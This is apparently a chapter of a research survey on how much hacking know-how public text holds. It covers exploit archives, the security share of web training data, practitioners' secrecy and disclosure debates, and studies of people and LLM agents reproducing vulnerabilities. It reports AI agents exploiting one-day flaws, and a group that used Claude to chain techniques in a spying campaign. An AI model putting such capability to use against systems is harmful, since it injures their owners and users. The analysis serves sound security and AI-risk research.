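Disclosed bug bounty reports are closer to a record of an attempt, though they usually leave out the search that led to the flaw. A company pays an outsider for finding a flaw and may later agree to publish the report. The report contains the steps and evidence that persuaded the company, and sometimes an argument about whether the flaw mattered, from which a learner can see what professionals count as serious. Hunter, a bounty site for open-source software, accounts for 3,812 of the reports that Dang and colleagues gathered. Larger bounty platforms also publish reports, but only those that the people involved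 choose to release, so the number of public reports is a poor guide to the number of flaws found.

### Logs and video

Terminal logs would be excellent material for learning to hack if there were enough of them. Free programs can record a whole session, and some websites host the recordings. Universities have released command histories from security exercises. Defenders also collect logs from honeypots, decoy machines they leave exposed to watch intruders.

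These logs all have drawbacks. A bare command history lacks the output, so the reader can't see what prompted the next command. Honeypots mostly record automated attacks, which repeat the same script against thousands of addresses. People who record demonstrations often rehearse them first, so the recordings leave out their earlier failures.

Nobody seems to have counted complete hacking logs, but researchers treat them as scarce. Zhuo and colleagues used models to generate synthetic logs from writeups, partly because the original challenges no longer ran. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and lists the scarcity of good training data among the field's three main open problems. Most walkthroughs contain excerpts from command logs, but complete sessions, with the mistakes left in, appear to be rare.

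Models may soon be the main source of complete logs, if they aren't already. A CTF test of a model can save every command and reply automatically, and Ji and colleagues studied the logs from several earlier tests. These logs include the failures that people leave out, but they show how models hack and may contain little of what skilled people do without mentioning it.

A hacking video can show every command, its output and every failed attempt. The easiest way to turn it into text is to transcribe the speech, but this loses most of the technical content because hackers type their commands and seldom read them aloud. For example, if a presenter says "let's see what's open here", types a scanning command with four options, gets 60 lines back and then says "okay, there's an old web server, that looks promising", the transcript includes both remarks but omits the tool, its options and nearly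 all of the output.

This loss can be easy to miss in a long transcript. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, but most of them express goals, guesses and reactions to failure, which a command log lacks. A transcript and a log of the same session would together come close to a full trajectory. Many demonstrations have no speech, only typing and perhaps music, so their transcripts are empty.

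Developers can recover much of the missing text by running character recognition on the video frames, and models that accept video can read the screen directly. Both cost more than transcribing speech. A model might also connect a video's transcript to a written walkthrough of the same practice machine. Exploit archives preserve little visual evidence. Dang and colleagues point out that many accept only text, so an author can't attach a screenshot or clip showing the attack working.

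### Copies, fakes and dead links

Half a million documents contain far fewer than half a million independent accounts. Dang and colleagues found PoCs for 49,667 CVEs, of which 51.7% had exactly one PoC and 307 had more than ten. Several PoCs for one flaw can be useful, since they may attack it in different ways, but some are copies. Among the 19,283 CVEs with more than one PoC in text form, 15.8% had duplicate submissions. The three archives with the most CVE-numbered reports held 64,238 such reports, covering only 33,218 different CVEs.

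The CVE numbers on public reports are often wrong or missing. One report on CXSecurity gives the code for a general type of weakness where the CVE number belongs. Another appeared three months before its flaw received a number, and nobody went back to add it. Someone searching by CVE number would miss both reports. Training on their text would still expose a model to the attacks, but the model might not connect them with the official descriptions of the flaws.

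Criminals post malware disguised as PoCs for recent flaws on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and it infects the computer of anyone who runs it. These fakes can't distort the total of 470,921 reports by much, since only 5,444 of those reports, about 1%, came from GitHub. They matter more for new flaws, where a fake may appear before any real exploit and readers have nothing to compare it with.

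A fake exploit is less dangerous to a model in pretraining than to a person, because the model is trained on the code without running it. The model may still learn a false account of how the flaw works. If a model downloads and runs a fake exploit during a task, the risk is the same as when a human tester does so.

Old material also disappears. Dang and colleagues identified 21 candidate archives but could use only 13, because three had closed and others, including WPScan, prohibited automated collection. One of the closed sites, SecurityFocus, was once among the main places to read about new flaws. The NVD still contains 11,222 exploit references that point to it, and *VulZoo* (2024), which assembled a large vulnerability dataset, reports another 1,605 links to it that should lead to fixes. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar problem on CTFtime, where many writeups were little more than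 a link to another website or an abandoned repository.

Dead links affect readers more than they affect training data. Developers train models on copies of the web that go back many years, so a page that vanished in 2020 may survive in a copy from 2013. A model could therefore have learned a technique from a page that readers can no longer find.

### How much reaches a training corpus

Two teams have measured how much security text is in FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages for training models. In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to tell security texts from random web pages and used it to score every text in FineWeb from 0 to 1. To choose a cut-off, they took 50 texts from each range of scores and had a larger model, GPT-4o, classify them as about security or not. They set the cut-off at 0.003, because fewer than half the texts below that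 score were about security. The texts above it came to 15.3 billion tokens, about 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion.

Suryanto and colleagues ran a different classifier on a version of FineWeb with 17.2 trillion tokens. They found 89.8 billion tokens of security text, or 0.52%, and the share rose steadily from the 2013 crawls to the 2024 crawls.

The second share is about five times the first, probably because the two classifiers were trained on different examples of what counts as security. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on material such as vulnerability entries, security blogs and security company websites. The RedSage classifier learned from Reddit and Stack Exchange posts and arXiv papers, with forum categories and tags as labels. A question about a forgotten router password could easily count as security under those labels.

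False alarms are also a problem when a subject is this rare. The RedSage classifier was right about 93.8% of the texts it flagged in a test, but security texts were probably much more common in the test than they are on the web. If three pages in every thousand were about security, and the classifier found them all but wrongly flagged two others, two-fifths of the pages it flagged would be mistakes. A cautious estimate from both studies is that 0.1% to 0.5% of web text is about security in a broad sense, though the true figure could be a little lower.

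Only part of that text teaches anyone how to attack. Yu and colleagues gathered 191 million tokens by hand to train their classifier. Short vulnerability entries make up 51% of those tokens, and security companies' websites, including product descriptions and company profiles, make up another 34%. Suryanto and colleagues collected 850 million tokens from chosen sources, of which about 4% are tutorials and walkthroughs on offensive security. Neither collection is a random sample of the web, so these percentages can't be applied to FineWeb. They do suggest that a count of all security text greatly overstates how much of it teaches hacking.

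Much of the text is also repeated. Yu and colleagues cut their 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion by removing near-copies. In FineWeb, copies were removed within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times.

Cleaning may remove hacking text before anyone counts it. Yu and colleagues describe the rules behind C4, an older web corpus whose filters other developers have reused. One rule drops any page that contains a curly bracket, and others drop lines that mention JavaScript or lack a final punctuation mark. These rules get rid of menus and broken pages, but they can also remove exploit walkthroughs, because curly brackets are common in code and commands rarely end in a full stop. Yu and colleagues switched off the bracket and punctuation rules when they prepared their own security texts. A developer who applied all the rules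 would lose many of the pages that show how to hack, while keeping essays about hacking.

Both measurements cover only web pages. Developers also train models on large amounts of code, much of it from GitHub. Metasploit's source code is there under a permissive licence, so it is probably in many models' training data. Video transcripts may be another source, since speech recognition is now cheap enough to produce them in bulk. But the leading companies publish very little about what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how many exploit repositories or hacking videos a particular model was trained on.

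There is some indirect evidence that solutions end up in training data. He and colleagues list a test called CTFusion, which detected 71 cases in which models appeared to have memorised material. Success fell by 29% after the test's designers removed those cases. Memorised answers inflate a model's score, but they also confirm that its training data included at least some of what hackers publish.

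### How much a small share can teach

The PoC reports make a useful worked example. Assume that there are 471,000 of them, that each is 1,000 tokens long, and that all of them appear exactly once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Then:

471,000 × 1,000 = 0.47 billion tokens

0.47 billion ÷ 15,000 billion ≈ 0.003%

The weakest assumption is the length of the reports. The share would be about 0.001% if they were as short as the average NVD entry, and about 0.06% if they were as long as 0xdf's walkthroughs. The true average length is probably much closer to the short end, because many PoCs are a few dozen lines of code or a brief bug report. Duplicates, missing pages and filters would also change the share, but only very large errors would bring it near 1%.

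At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading for eight hours every day would need about eight years to finish 0.47 billion tokens. That is a tiny percentage of the corpus because the rest of the corpus is enormous. A model doesn't learn less from a PoC just because the corpus also contains recipes and football reports. The other text does compete for capacity in the model, but a large model has a great deal of it.

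Hacking text is also more repetitive than its volume suggests. Dang and colleagues note that PoCs for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form, tend to follow similar steps and use the same few inputs. A model doesn't need thousands of examples to learn such a pattern, and it can apply the pattern to a program that no PoC mentions, at least if it recognises that the attack could work there.

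Experiments support the idea that distinct text matters more than volume. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each on 0.23 billion tokens of security text, one with near-copies removed and one with them left in. The version trained without near-copies did clearly better on multiple-choice security questions. Since the amount of training was the same, the advantage must have come from the greater variety of pages.

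In its main experiment, the same team trained the Llama model on about 2.8 billion tokens of security text, and the model's combined score on a set of security tests rose by 15.88%. Meta had already trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the security text added only about 0.02%. Much of it was probably similar to text already in Meta's training data, which suggests that timing and concentration matter as well as quantity. A developer can get the same benefit by giving security text more weight in mid-training. However, the tests consist mostly of questions, so a better score doesn't show that the model could complete more attacks.

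The estimate also leaves out the general computing text that explains most of what a PoC refers to. If that text counts, the relevant share of the corpus is much larger than 0.003%, though nobody can say exactly which text is relevant.

A small share of the training data is a bigger problem for rare details. Models generally recall a fact better if it appears many times in different wordings, and over half of the CVEs with any PoC have only one. A model may therefore explain a whole class of flaws very well but get wrong the exact request that triggers one of them in a particular version of a program. A human expert would look that up, and a model with web access can do the same. The remaining difficult cases are those where the only page has disappeared or nobody wrote the detail down.

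## What practitioners publish and what they keep private

Hackers deliberately keep some details out of public text and leave out others because they cannot explain them. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, so most of the evidence about what is missing comes from practitioners' own accounts, with some from leaks, budgets and incident reports.

### A custom of giving knowledge away

Hackers were publishing their methods before the web existed. Phrack, a magazine by and for hackers, began in 1985 and circulated over telephone lines. Skyper, its editor from 2000 to 2005, said on Rhysider's podcast Darknet Diaries that the name combines "hacking" with "phreaking", which meant manipulating telephone networks, mainly to make free calls that were hard to trace. In *A Memory of Sparks*, TMZ (2025), a current editor, associates those years with a belief that knowledge should be free.

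Phrack's editors say they share their failures as well as their discoveries, along with "the stories of how we came to know things". Most walkthroughs leave those stories out. The editors are describing an ideal, though, and nobody has counted how many articles meet it.

Researchers posted new flaws, often with working code, on two mailing lists, Bugtraq from 1993 and Full Disclosure from 2002. Metasploit then gave them a common format for exploits. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks on clients, describes an unspoken contract that anyone who worked something out would share it with the community. Typically one person wrote the first post about a technique, another built a tool for it and a third worked out how to detect it. Beginners could learn for free, and defenders could see the techniques they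 faced.

### The dispute over releasing tools

Criminals and spies also read these posts. Fussell says that every offensive tool released publicly eventually reaches people who use it without permission. State hackers were routinely using Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers, almost as soon as it came out. Some practitioners conclude that publishing tools makes attacks easier. Others reply that defenders need the tools to test themselves, and that capable attackers will develop the same methods anyway, in secret. According to an opinion article in SC Media, withholding proof-of-concept code in the age of AI weakens defenders without stopping attackers, though reckless disclosure can also do real harm.

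The two camps seem to have different attackers in mind. A public tool is mostly a convenience for an agency with its own exploit developers, but it gives a petty criminal something he could not have made. The Mimikatz case fits either view, because the spies who quickly adopted it might have managed without it.

Tools also let people attack without learning how. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) contrasts "script kiddies", who ran other people's programs and understood little about them, with the L0pht, whose members told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The number of potential attackers grew as attack programs spread, and the article argues that AI is now increasing it dramatically.

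### Is the custom weakening?

Fussell used to think the benefits of sharing usually outweighed the harm, but he doubts this will hold much longer. Blog posts, code and recorded talks can become training data, which models then use to help anyone who asks. Six years ago, he says, an inexperienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, work through failures and build "muscle memory", which gave defenders time to react. He thinks this delay is shrinking. He expects advanced work to move into invite-only channels where members trust one another not to let it be scraped, while basic material stays public.

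This is one practitioner's forecast, and he gives no measurements of the delay. He also has a professional interest in the outcome, since he points out that techniques stay effective longer when experts keep them private. But his account of the delay is useful. People spent the hours in the lab working out what the blog post had omitted, so a model that shortens that time must get the missing part elsewhere, perhaps from other texts or its own trial and error.

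He mentions three early signs of the move toward keeping techniques private: conference speakers who describe a technique without releasing the code, tools shared only with known testers, and vendors that vet their customers. He doesn't say how common any of these is. Contributors were still adding modules to Metasploit in 2025, so the older custom of releasing code publicly clearly continues.

The evidence of change is firmer for how maintainers handle repairs. When someone reports a flaw privately, developers often agree on an embargo, a period of silence in which they prepare the repair. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux developer, has largely given up on embargoes. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Tarreau (2026) explained that if one person used a language model to find a flaw, others could find it too, and users stay exposed for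 as long as the developers wait. He now releases the repair promptly and removes unneeded details from the commit message, the note that explains a change to the code.

A case from the same year supports his reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a fix ready. Microsoft confirmed that attackers were using it within a day.

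Tarreau's practice makes the repair public sooner, but with less explanation. Students lose a chance to learn from that explanation, which might have taught them how the flaw arose and how an attacker could reach it. Attackers lose less, because the changed code is still public and shows where the flaw was.

### Secret is different from tacit

Collins counted secrets as a form of tacit knowledge, but separating the two helps in judging what a model could learn. An exploit that a government keeps secret is already written down in full as runnable code, so a leak would immediately make it public knowledge. A tester may be willing to share her sense that a server's reply looks wrong, but not know how to teach it.

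In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. About a month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. WannaCry's developers needed some skill to build the exploit into their program, but they didn't need to repeat the agency's research.

Real operations usually depend on both tools and expertise. Project Raven, a surveillance operation in the United Arab Emirates, employed former American intelligence staff and used a secret tool called Karma to break into iPhones. The Conversation's *Cyber spies for hire* argues that the operation could not have worked without both the tool and people with the experience to use it and train others. The article also notes that export controls cover some such tools, but that governments have paid much less attention to the expertise.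 A rival who stole a copy of Karma would have gained the tool but only part of the expertise.

The largest recent secret can almost certainly be written down. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. The weaknesses are mathematical, and mathematicians can normally write up such a result clearly enough for a competent stranger to check it.

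Secrecy of this kind doesn't stop other people from making the same discovery. The two companies accept this and cite the existence of other research labs as a reason to replace the affected cryptography quickly. A method's absence from public text is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find it.

### Buyers, agencies and the law

Some of what practitioners keep private is for sale. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit for one can be worth a great deal to a government. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's *From Chaos to Capability* describes an American market in which researchers sell flaws, brokers set prices and contractors maintain tools for intelligence agencies, the military and the police. It draws on a private meeting of thirty experts in October 2025. US Cyber Command's budget line for "cyber weapon payloads" was $160.75 million in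 the year to September 2025, with an estimated $98.6 million for the year after.

Much of the money buys services. Under many of these contracts, a company supplies engineers to develop and manage a platform instead of delivering a finished exploit, partly because targets change. An experienced exploit developer told the meeting that a single Apple update can force a whole set of developers to rework their products. So a complete written copy of such a tool would quickly lose value without the people who maintain it. Some customers never get a written account because they buy sealed products that may not reveal how they break into the target.

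Outsiders know even less about how states train their operators. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports an "almost complete lack of primary evidence" on operations by Britain's National Cyber Force, even though the force funded the book. In one chapter, Carolyn Swinney, a serving Royal Air Force officer, argues that Britain's main difficulty in combining cyber and electronic warfare is cultural rather than technical. If she is right, a new recruit could have every manual and still lack something that people learn by working together. Max Smeets, a scholar of military cyber operations interviewed in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, has written a book on why so many states struggle to build a military cyber force.

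In 2021 a disgruntled member of the Conti ransomware operation leaked its internal manual for recruits, a kind of document outsiders rarely see. Researchers at Cisco Talos translated it and judged it thorough enough to help even amateurs carry out attacks. It relied heavily on widely available tools. So at least one successful group had written down much of its routine work and kept the document private. The leak is weak evidence about intelligence agencies, whose targets are usually better defended and whose staff have more reason to stay hidden.

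Governments also influence what researchers may publish. Rules that took effect in China in September 2021 require product makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix is available, and they may not share undisclosed flaws with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The rules also ban the release of tools made specifically to exploit such flaws for harm.

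The ministry soon showed that it took the rules seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to the volunteers who maintain it. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Under such rules, a full account of a flaw can be held in a government database for weeks before anyone else may read it. The rules probably delay public write-ups more often than they prevent them, since the main restriction lifts once a fix is available.

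### Break-ins that need no exploit

Many practitioners think outsiders focus too much on exploits. At the meeting that DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus describe, participants said that a large share of real operations need no zero-day, because stolen passwords or human mistakes often get an attacker the same result for much less money.

Volodymyr Styran and Denys Yashchuk tested the idea on Russian operations. *Between Two Nerds* (Uren and The Grugq, 2026) identifies both as members of Ukraine's cyber security agency. The pair studied 46 incident reports from CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's emergency response team, and recorded at each stage whether investigators had confirmed a software exploit. Styran's blog post *Exploits Were Never the Point* (arunninghacker, 2026) reports that attackers got in without an exploit in 58% of cases, and that 35% of the operations succeeded without one at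 any stage. The researchers found no exploits used to keep access, control the compromised machines or remove data. Intruders did those things with stolen passwords and the victim's own administrative tools.

The study counts only confirmed exploits, so it may leave out some that investigators missed. Styran says that exploits matter almost entirely at the point of entry. But if 42% of operations used one to get in and 65% used one at any stage, at least 23% used one only after entry, unless the two percentages are based on different sets of operations. He also cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that 79% of intrusions involve no malware, but that figure doesn't measure exploit use, since an attacker can exploit a flaw without installing anything.

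Newer figures from ordinary breaches partly weaken Styran's case. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with exploitation, which passed stolen passwords for the first time in the annual report's 19 years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's share as 20%, the figure Styran cited. More than two-thirds of breaches in the 2026 report still began some other way.

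Old flaws also contributed more to the rise than secret ones. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise to slow repairs and notes that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. An attacker who relies on such delays can use public exploits.

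### How well the rest is documented

Anyone can read about the common ways to steal a password or abuse an administrative tool. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious use of its Claude models. They matched each of the 13,873 actions they recorded to a category in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. In related work by Verizon and Anthropic, fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

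The team chose accounts with enough detail to fit the catalogue, so it would probably have missed activity that was hard to classify, which makes the perfect match less impressive. A category is also only a label. A reader can learn from one that intruders move between machines with stolen passwords, but not which machine to try next or when to stop because an administrator has noticed.

Guru and colleagues found that the catalogue had no entry for those decisions. The most dangerous group in their data used Claude to run a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did, but it differed from them in having software that let the model link the techniques together and choose many of the next steps itself. The missing entries evidently didn't stop the model from making such choices, though a person still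 directed the final removal of data.

The practitioners in the Ukrainian study named the same gap. They thought the most undervalued part of the craft was analysis during an operation, which means understanding the target and its defenders and choosing when to act. arunninghacker describes operators who get into a network and then can't achieve anything there.

### What testimony cannot measure

Practitioners are good at identifying where the written record is thin but much worse at estimating how thin it is. The Ukrainian study is an unusually clear example, because 25 professional testers also estimated how often operations use exploits. They correctly described heavy use at entry and much less afterwards, but their estimated rates were 14 to 55 percentage points higher than those in the incident reports. Some of the difference may be real, since testers work for clients in peacetime and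 the reports describe a war. Even so, exploit use is fairly easy to count, and testers would find it harder to estimate how much of their own skill is unwritten.

An estimate based on what experts say they keep private would run into Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can explain. Experts are more likely to mention secrets they are aware of keeping, which may make unpublished exploits seem a larger share of private knowledge than they are. Others stay silent because of contracts or security clearances, and those who do speak often sell the expertise they describe as scarce.

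Testimony about AI's abilities also goes out of date quickly. At the October 2025 meeting, participants said that AI had not yet produced any public leap in exploit development. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

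## What happens when people and machines follow public reports

The most direct way to test a written account of a vulnerability is to follow it, which security researchers call reproducing the vulnerability. For flaws in how a program handles memory, a crash usually counts as success, so reproduction requires less than a break-in. But the researcher also has to rebuild the target, sometimes many years later, while an attacker's target is already running.

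### Five analysts and 368 flaws

In a test by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, five analysts with experience of writing exploits tried to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux software from public reports. The test took about 3,600 hours. The flaws had been reported over 17 years up to 2017. Of these, 291 had CVE numbers, and the other 77 came from Exploit Database and had none.

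To test the reports rather than the analysts' skill, the team limited the analysts in the first round to what the reports contained and a fixed set of defaults that stood in for common sense. If no report named an operating system, the analysts installed a version of Linux from about the year of the report. If no report explained how to compile the program, they used the standard commands. They counted a case as a failure if they could not find the software's version or a PoC.

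The analysts reproduced fewer than half of the flaws covered by any one of the five websites that the CVE entries cited most. Success ranged from 4.5% (SecurityTracker) to 43.8% (Openwall), with Exploit Database at 29.5%. Pooling the five sites gave about the same rate as Openwall alone, 43.9%, but covered 287 flaws instead of 153. The analysts then followed every link, and the links within those links, to 4,694 pages in all. With these, they reproduced 62.5% of the flaws with CVE numbers, but only about a quarter of those without. Overall, they reproduced 202 of 368 flaws (54.9%) in the first round.

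In the second round the team lifted the restrictions. The analysts debugged the software, read and changed its source code, tried other operating systems and searched the web for hints. After another 2,000 hours they had reproduced 151 more flaws, for a total of 353, or 95.9%. None of the five analysts could reproduce the remaining 15.

For 151 of the 353 flaws that turned out to be reproducible, about 43%, the public text and routine knowledge were not enough, and an expert had to rebuild what was missing. Each of those successes took about 13 hours on average, including the time spent on the 15 failures. None of the flaws from 2001 to 2003 were reproduced in the first round, while those from 2016 and 2017 had the highest success rate of any period, even though fewer pages described each one.

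### The details that stopped people

The next table compares how often each detail was still missing after Mu and colleagues pooled all sources with how often a wrong default for that detail caused the failure.

| Detail | Flaws with the detail missing | Failures traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| How to install or compile the software | 95.1% | 43 |
| How to configure it | 87.7% | 6 |
| How to confirm that the flaw appeared | 35.8% | 0 |
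| How to use the PoC to trigger the flaw | 26.4% | 74 |
| Operating system | 22.8% | 4 |
| The PoC itself | 11.7% | 38 |
| Software version | 0.3% | 1 |

The failures total 166, the number left after the first round. The analysts never reproduced 15 of them, so some of the diagnoses must be uncertain.

Reports mostly leave out what their readers can supply. For 96.5% of the flaws that people reproduced in the first round, the reports gave no installation instructions, and the standard commands were enough. Economists' idea of a codebook predicts this, since professionals don't write down what every colleague already knows. The omissions caused problems when the setup wasn't standard. Some flaws in ProFTPD, a file-transfer server, exist only if the server was compiled with an optional feature. Three flaws in a set of basic Linux tools existed only in a version modified by one distributor,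 SUSE, although the report attributed them to a general release.

The analysts had the most trouble working out how to trigger the flaw. A PoC may be a program, a damaged file or a long string of characters, and its author may not explain how to use it. In one case the PoC only generated another file, which the analyst had to process again before feeding it to the vulnerable program. The analysts also found and corrected mistakes in 33 PoCs. Some of the mistakes were only typos, but when a file was missing, the analysts sometimes needed days or weeks to recreate it.

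The team then surveyed 43 security professionals from ten other institutions, about half of whom had more than five years' experience. When asked what reports often omit, 15 named the PoC, 13 the trigger method and only one the software version. To fill the gaps, 35 said they read and modify the PoC, 31 compare the code before and after the repair, and 30 guess from experience. Only 18 ask friends or colleagues. Hackers therefore seem to depend on personal contact much less than the British laboratories in Collins's study of lasers, none of which succeeded without it. The survey doesn't rule out that more contact would help them, though. In the team's own experience, questions posted online about reproducing a flaw rarely get useful answers.

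### How many known flaws have a public exploit

Memory flaws in Linux programs are a narrow sample. Dang and colleagues matched their 470,921 PoC reports from 13 archives against all 234,982 CVEs in the catalogue in July 2024. They found at least one report for 49,667 CVEs, or 21.1%.

PoCs are more common for the flaws an attacker would most want to use. They existed for 43.8% of code injection flaws, which let an attacker make a program run commands of their choosing, but for 10.3% of flaws that let a program read slightly too much memory. On an older severity scale, 29.7% of the most severe flaws had a PoC, compared with 11.5% of the least severe.

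The 21.1% probably understates how many flaws have a public exploit, because the matching depended on CVE numbers and only 18.5% of the reports carry one. The other 383,670 reports could not count towards coverage. Many are ordinary bug reports, but if one in ten described a different CVE counted as having no PoC, coverage would rise to about 37%. Exploits also appear in places the team did not search. The links that the National Vulnerability Database labels as exploits lead to 3,329 web domains, many of them small sites. The figure is best read as the share of flaws for which a search by CVE number in the main archives finds something.

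### Nine components of an exploit report

Finding a report doesn't mean that it contains enough to follow. Dang and colleagues defined nine components of a good one:

- For setting up the target: the test platform, usually an operating system, and the software version.
- For triggering the flaw: the steps, the PoC code, and a "verification oracle", which is the sign that the attempt worked, such as a particular error message.
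- For background: the title, author, date of publication and references.

Their measure of completeness covers all of these except the code. On average a report had 70.3% of the eight components, hence the paper's finding that about 30% of the key components are missing. The title, author and date raise this average, because more than nine reports in ten have them. But the four components that a reader needs to reproduce a flaw were present only 53% of the time on average. Trigger steps appeared in 58.0% of reports and a verification oracle in 0.8%.

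A low score can also be misleading. Metasploit modules scored zero for trigger steps, but a module is a program that carries out the steps itself. Red Hat's bug tracker, which requires a 29-field form, had the highest score, 80.5%, while Openwall, which accepts posts in any format, had the lowest, 22.7%. Yet Openwall was the most useful single site in the test by Mu and colleagues, and Red Hat's tracker worked for fewer than one flaw in ten. The two studies sampled different reports, but the contrast suggests that a careful post by someone who understands the flaw is more useful than a completed form.

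### Following the reports

Dang and colleagues also had people try to reproduce flaws from the reports. They sampled 150 CVEs of 32 types, each with at least one PoC report, and recruited ten researchers with more than three years of security experience. The researchers worked in two groups that each attempted all 150 and then compared results. Using only the reports, they reproduced 42 of the 150 flaws (28.0%). This is well below the 54.9% in the earlier study, but the rules were stricter, since the earlier analysts had a set of defaults and could read every page that a CVE entry linked to.

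The researchers then reproduced 76 more using their own knowledge, other reports and a chatbot, bringing the total to 118, or 78.7%. For 27 of the 76, they merged several reports of the same flaw. In 37 cases the chatbot filled in a missing detail, such as which operating system would suit a given version of a web server. In nine it explained an error message, and in three it rewrote an old exploit so that it no longer needed outdated software.

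Flaws were much easier to reproduce when the report included working code than when it only described what to click or type. The researchers directly reproduced 34 of the 83 flaws with code and eventually reproduced 79. Of the 67 flaws with only a description or an input to enter, they directly reproduced 8 and eventually reproduced 39. The descriptive reports also took 5.5 hours each, compared with three for those with code, not counting the time to set up the software. The team suspects that people who write descriptive reports assume the reader already knows the system. Working code is less likely to leave out a step, because it wouldn't run without it.

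Multiplying 21.1% by 28.0% would give the wrong figure, 6%, for the share of known flaws that a reader could reproduce from public text. It leaves out flaws that a reader could reproduce without a matched PoC, by finding an exploit that lacks a CVE number or by working from the repaired code. It also uses the success rate of people who were forbidden to use what they knew. The higher rate of 78.7% would give 17%. Many of the failures also had nothing to do with the text. Of the 32 flaws that nobody could reproduce, 22 were in targets that the researchers could not rebuild, often because the software was closed or the old version had disappeared. Only eight attempts failed because a report was incomplete.

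### Combining accounts that omit different things

If different authors leave out different things, a reader can fill the gaps in one report from another. Dang and colleagues measured how much this could help, using three archives that often describe the same CVEs. When they combined all the reports on each flaw, the average share of the five components present rose from 51.8% to 73.6%.

Coverage of the test platform rose from 45.0% to 99.8%, because one of the three archives, Exploit Database, records it for every entry. Coverage of trigger steps rose only from 42.9% to 66.5%, so a third of the flaws still had no recognisable steps in any of the archives. The 66.5% is close to the roughly 67% expected if each flaw had two reports that omitted the steps independently (1 − 0.571² ≈ 0.67), though some flaws had more than two.

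In *Aligning Core Aspects*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2025) automated the merging for 173,170 reports from four archives. Every report lacked at least one of eight components, and the average report had 56% of the components. The program added information to 69,583 reports, about 40%. Most additions were lists of affected versions from CVE entries. Other PoC reports supplied trigger steps for about 5,000 reports and a verification oracle for 184. The team calls all 69,583 reports completed, even though some may have gained only a few version numbers, and the study did not test whether the additions helped anyone reproduce a flaw. Merging seems to work well for facts about the software but less well for instructions.

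### Giving the description to a model

A model that tries to reproduce a flaw is a useful comparison with the human analysts because it is trained on a large amount of text but can't ask a colleague for help. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-cited test of GPT-4 on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are already public but not yet repaired on the target. GPT-4 had a terminal and a web browser, and 11 of the flaws were published after its training data ended.

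With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries. Without it, GPT-4 exploited one (7%). Nine other models of the time exploited none even with the description. A CVE description contains little about how to carry out an attack, so it must have helped mainly by directing the model to the flaw. This explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4 without the description identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. GPT-4 took about as many actions with the description as without it, so searching for the flaw may have used up steps the model needed for the attack.

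The test behind the 87% figure favoured the model in some ways. The team had already set up the vulnerable software and left out flaws it could not reproduce. The model could also search the web, where it may have found more than the description. Single runs succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 each, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. The team compared this with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. Dang's researchers needed three to 5.5 hours, so half an hour looks optimistic and the saving may have been larger than the team thought.

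### Models that rebuild the target

Later systems also had to install the vulnerable software. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CVE-Genie, built from several copies of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. One copy collects the source code, the fix and any published advice. Others install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. Further copies review the results and send back work that looks wrong.

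CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. All 841 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised accounts of them. The success rate was 73% for libraries, which a single command can often install, 45% for web applications and 18% for desktop programs. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* found a similar pattern in a 2025 test of 80 web flaws, where agents coped well with simple libraries but failed on services with several components and a login.

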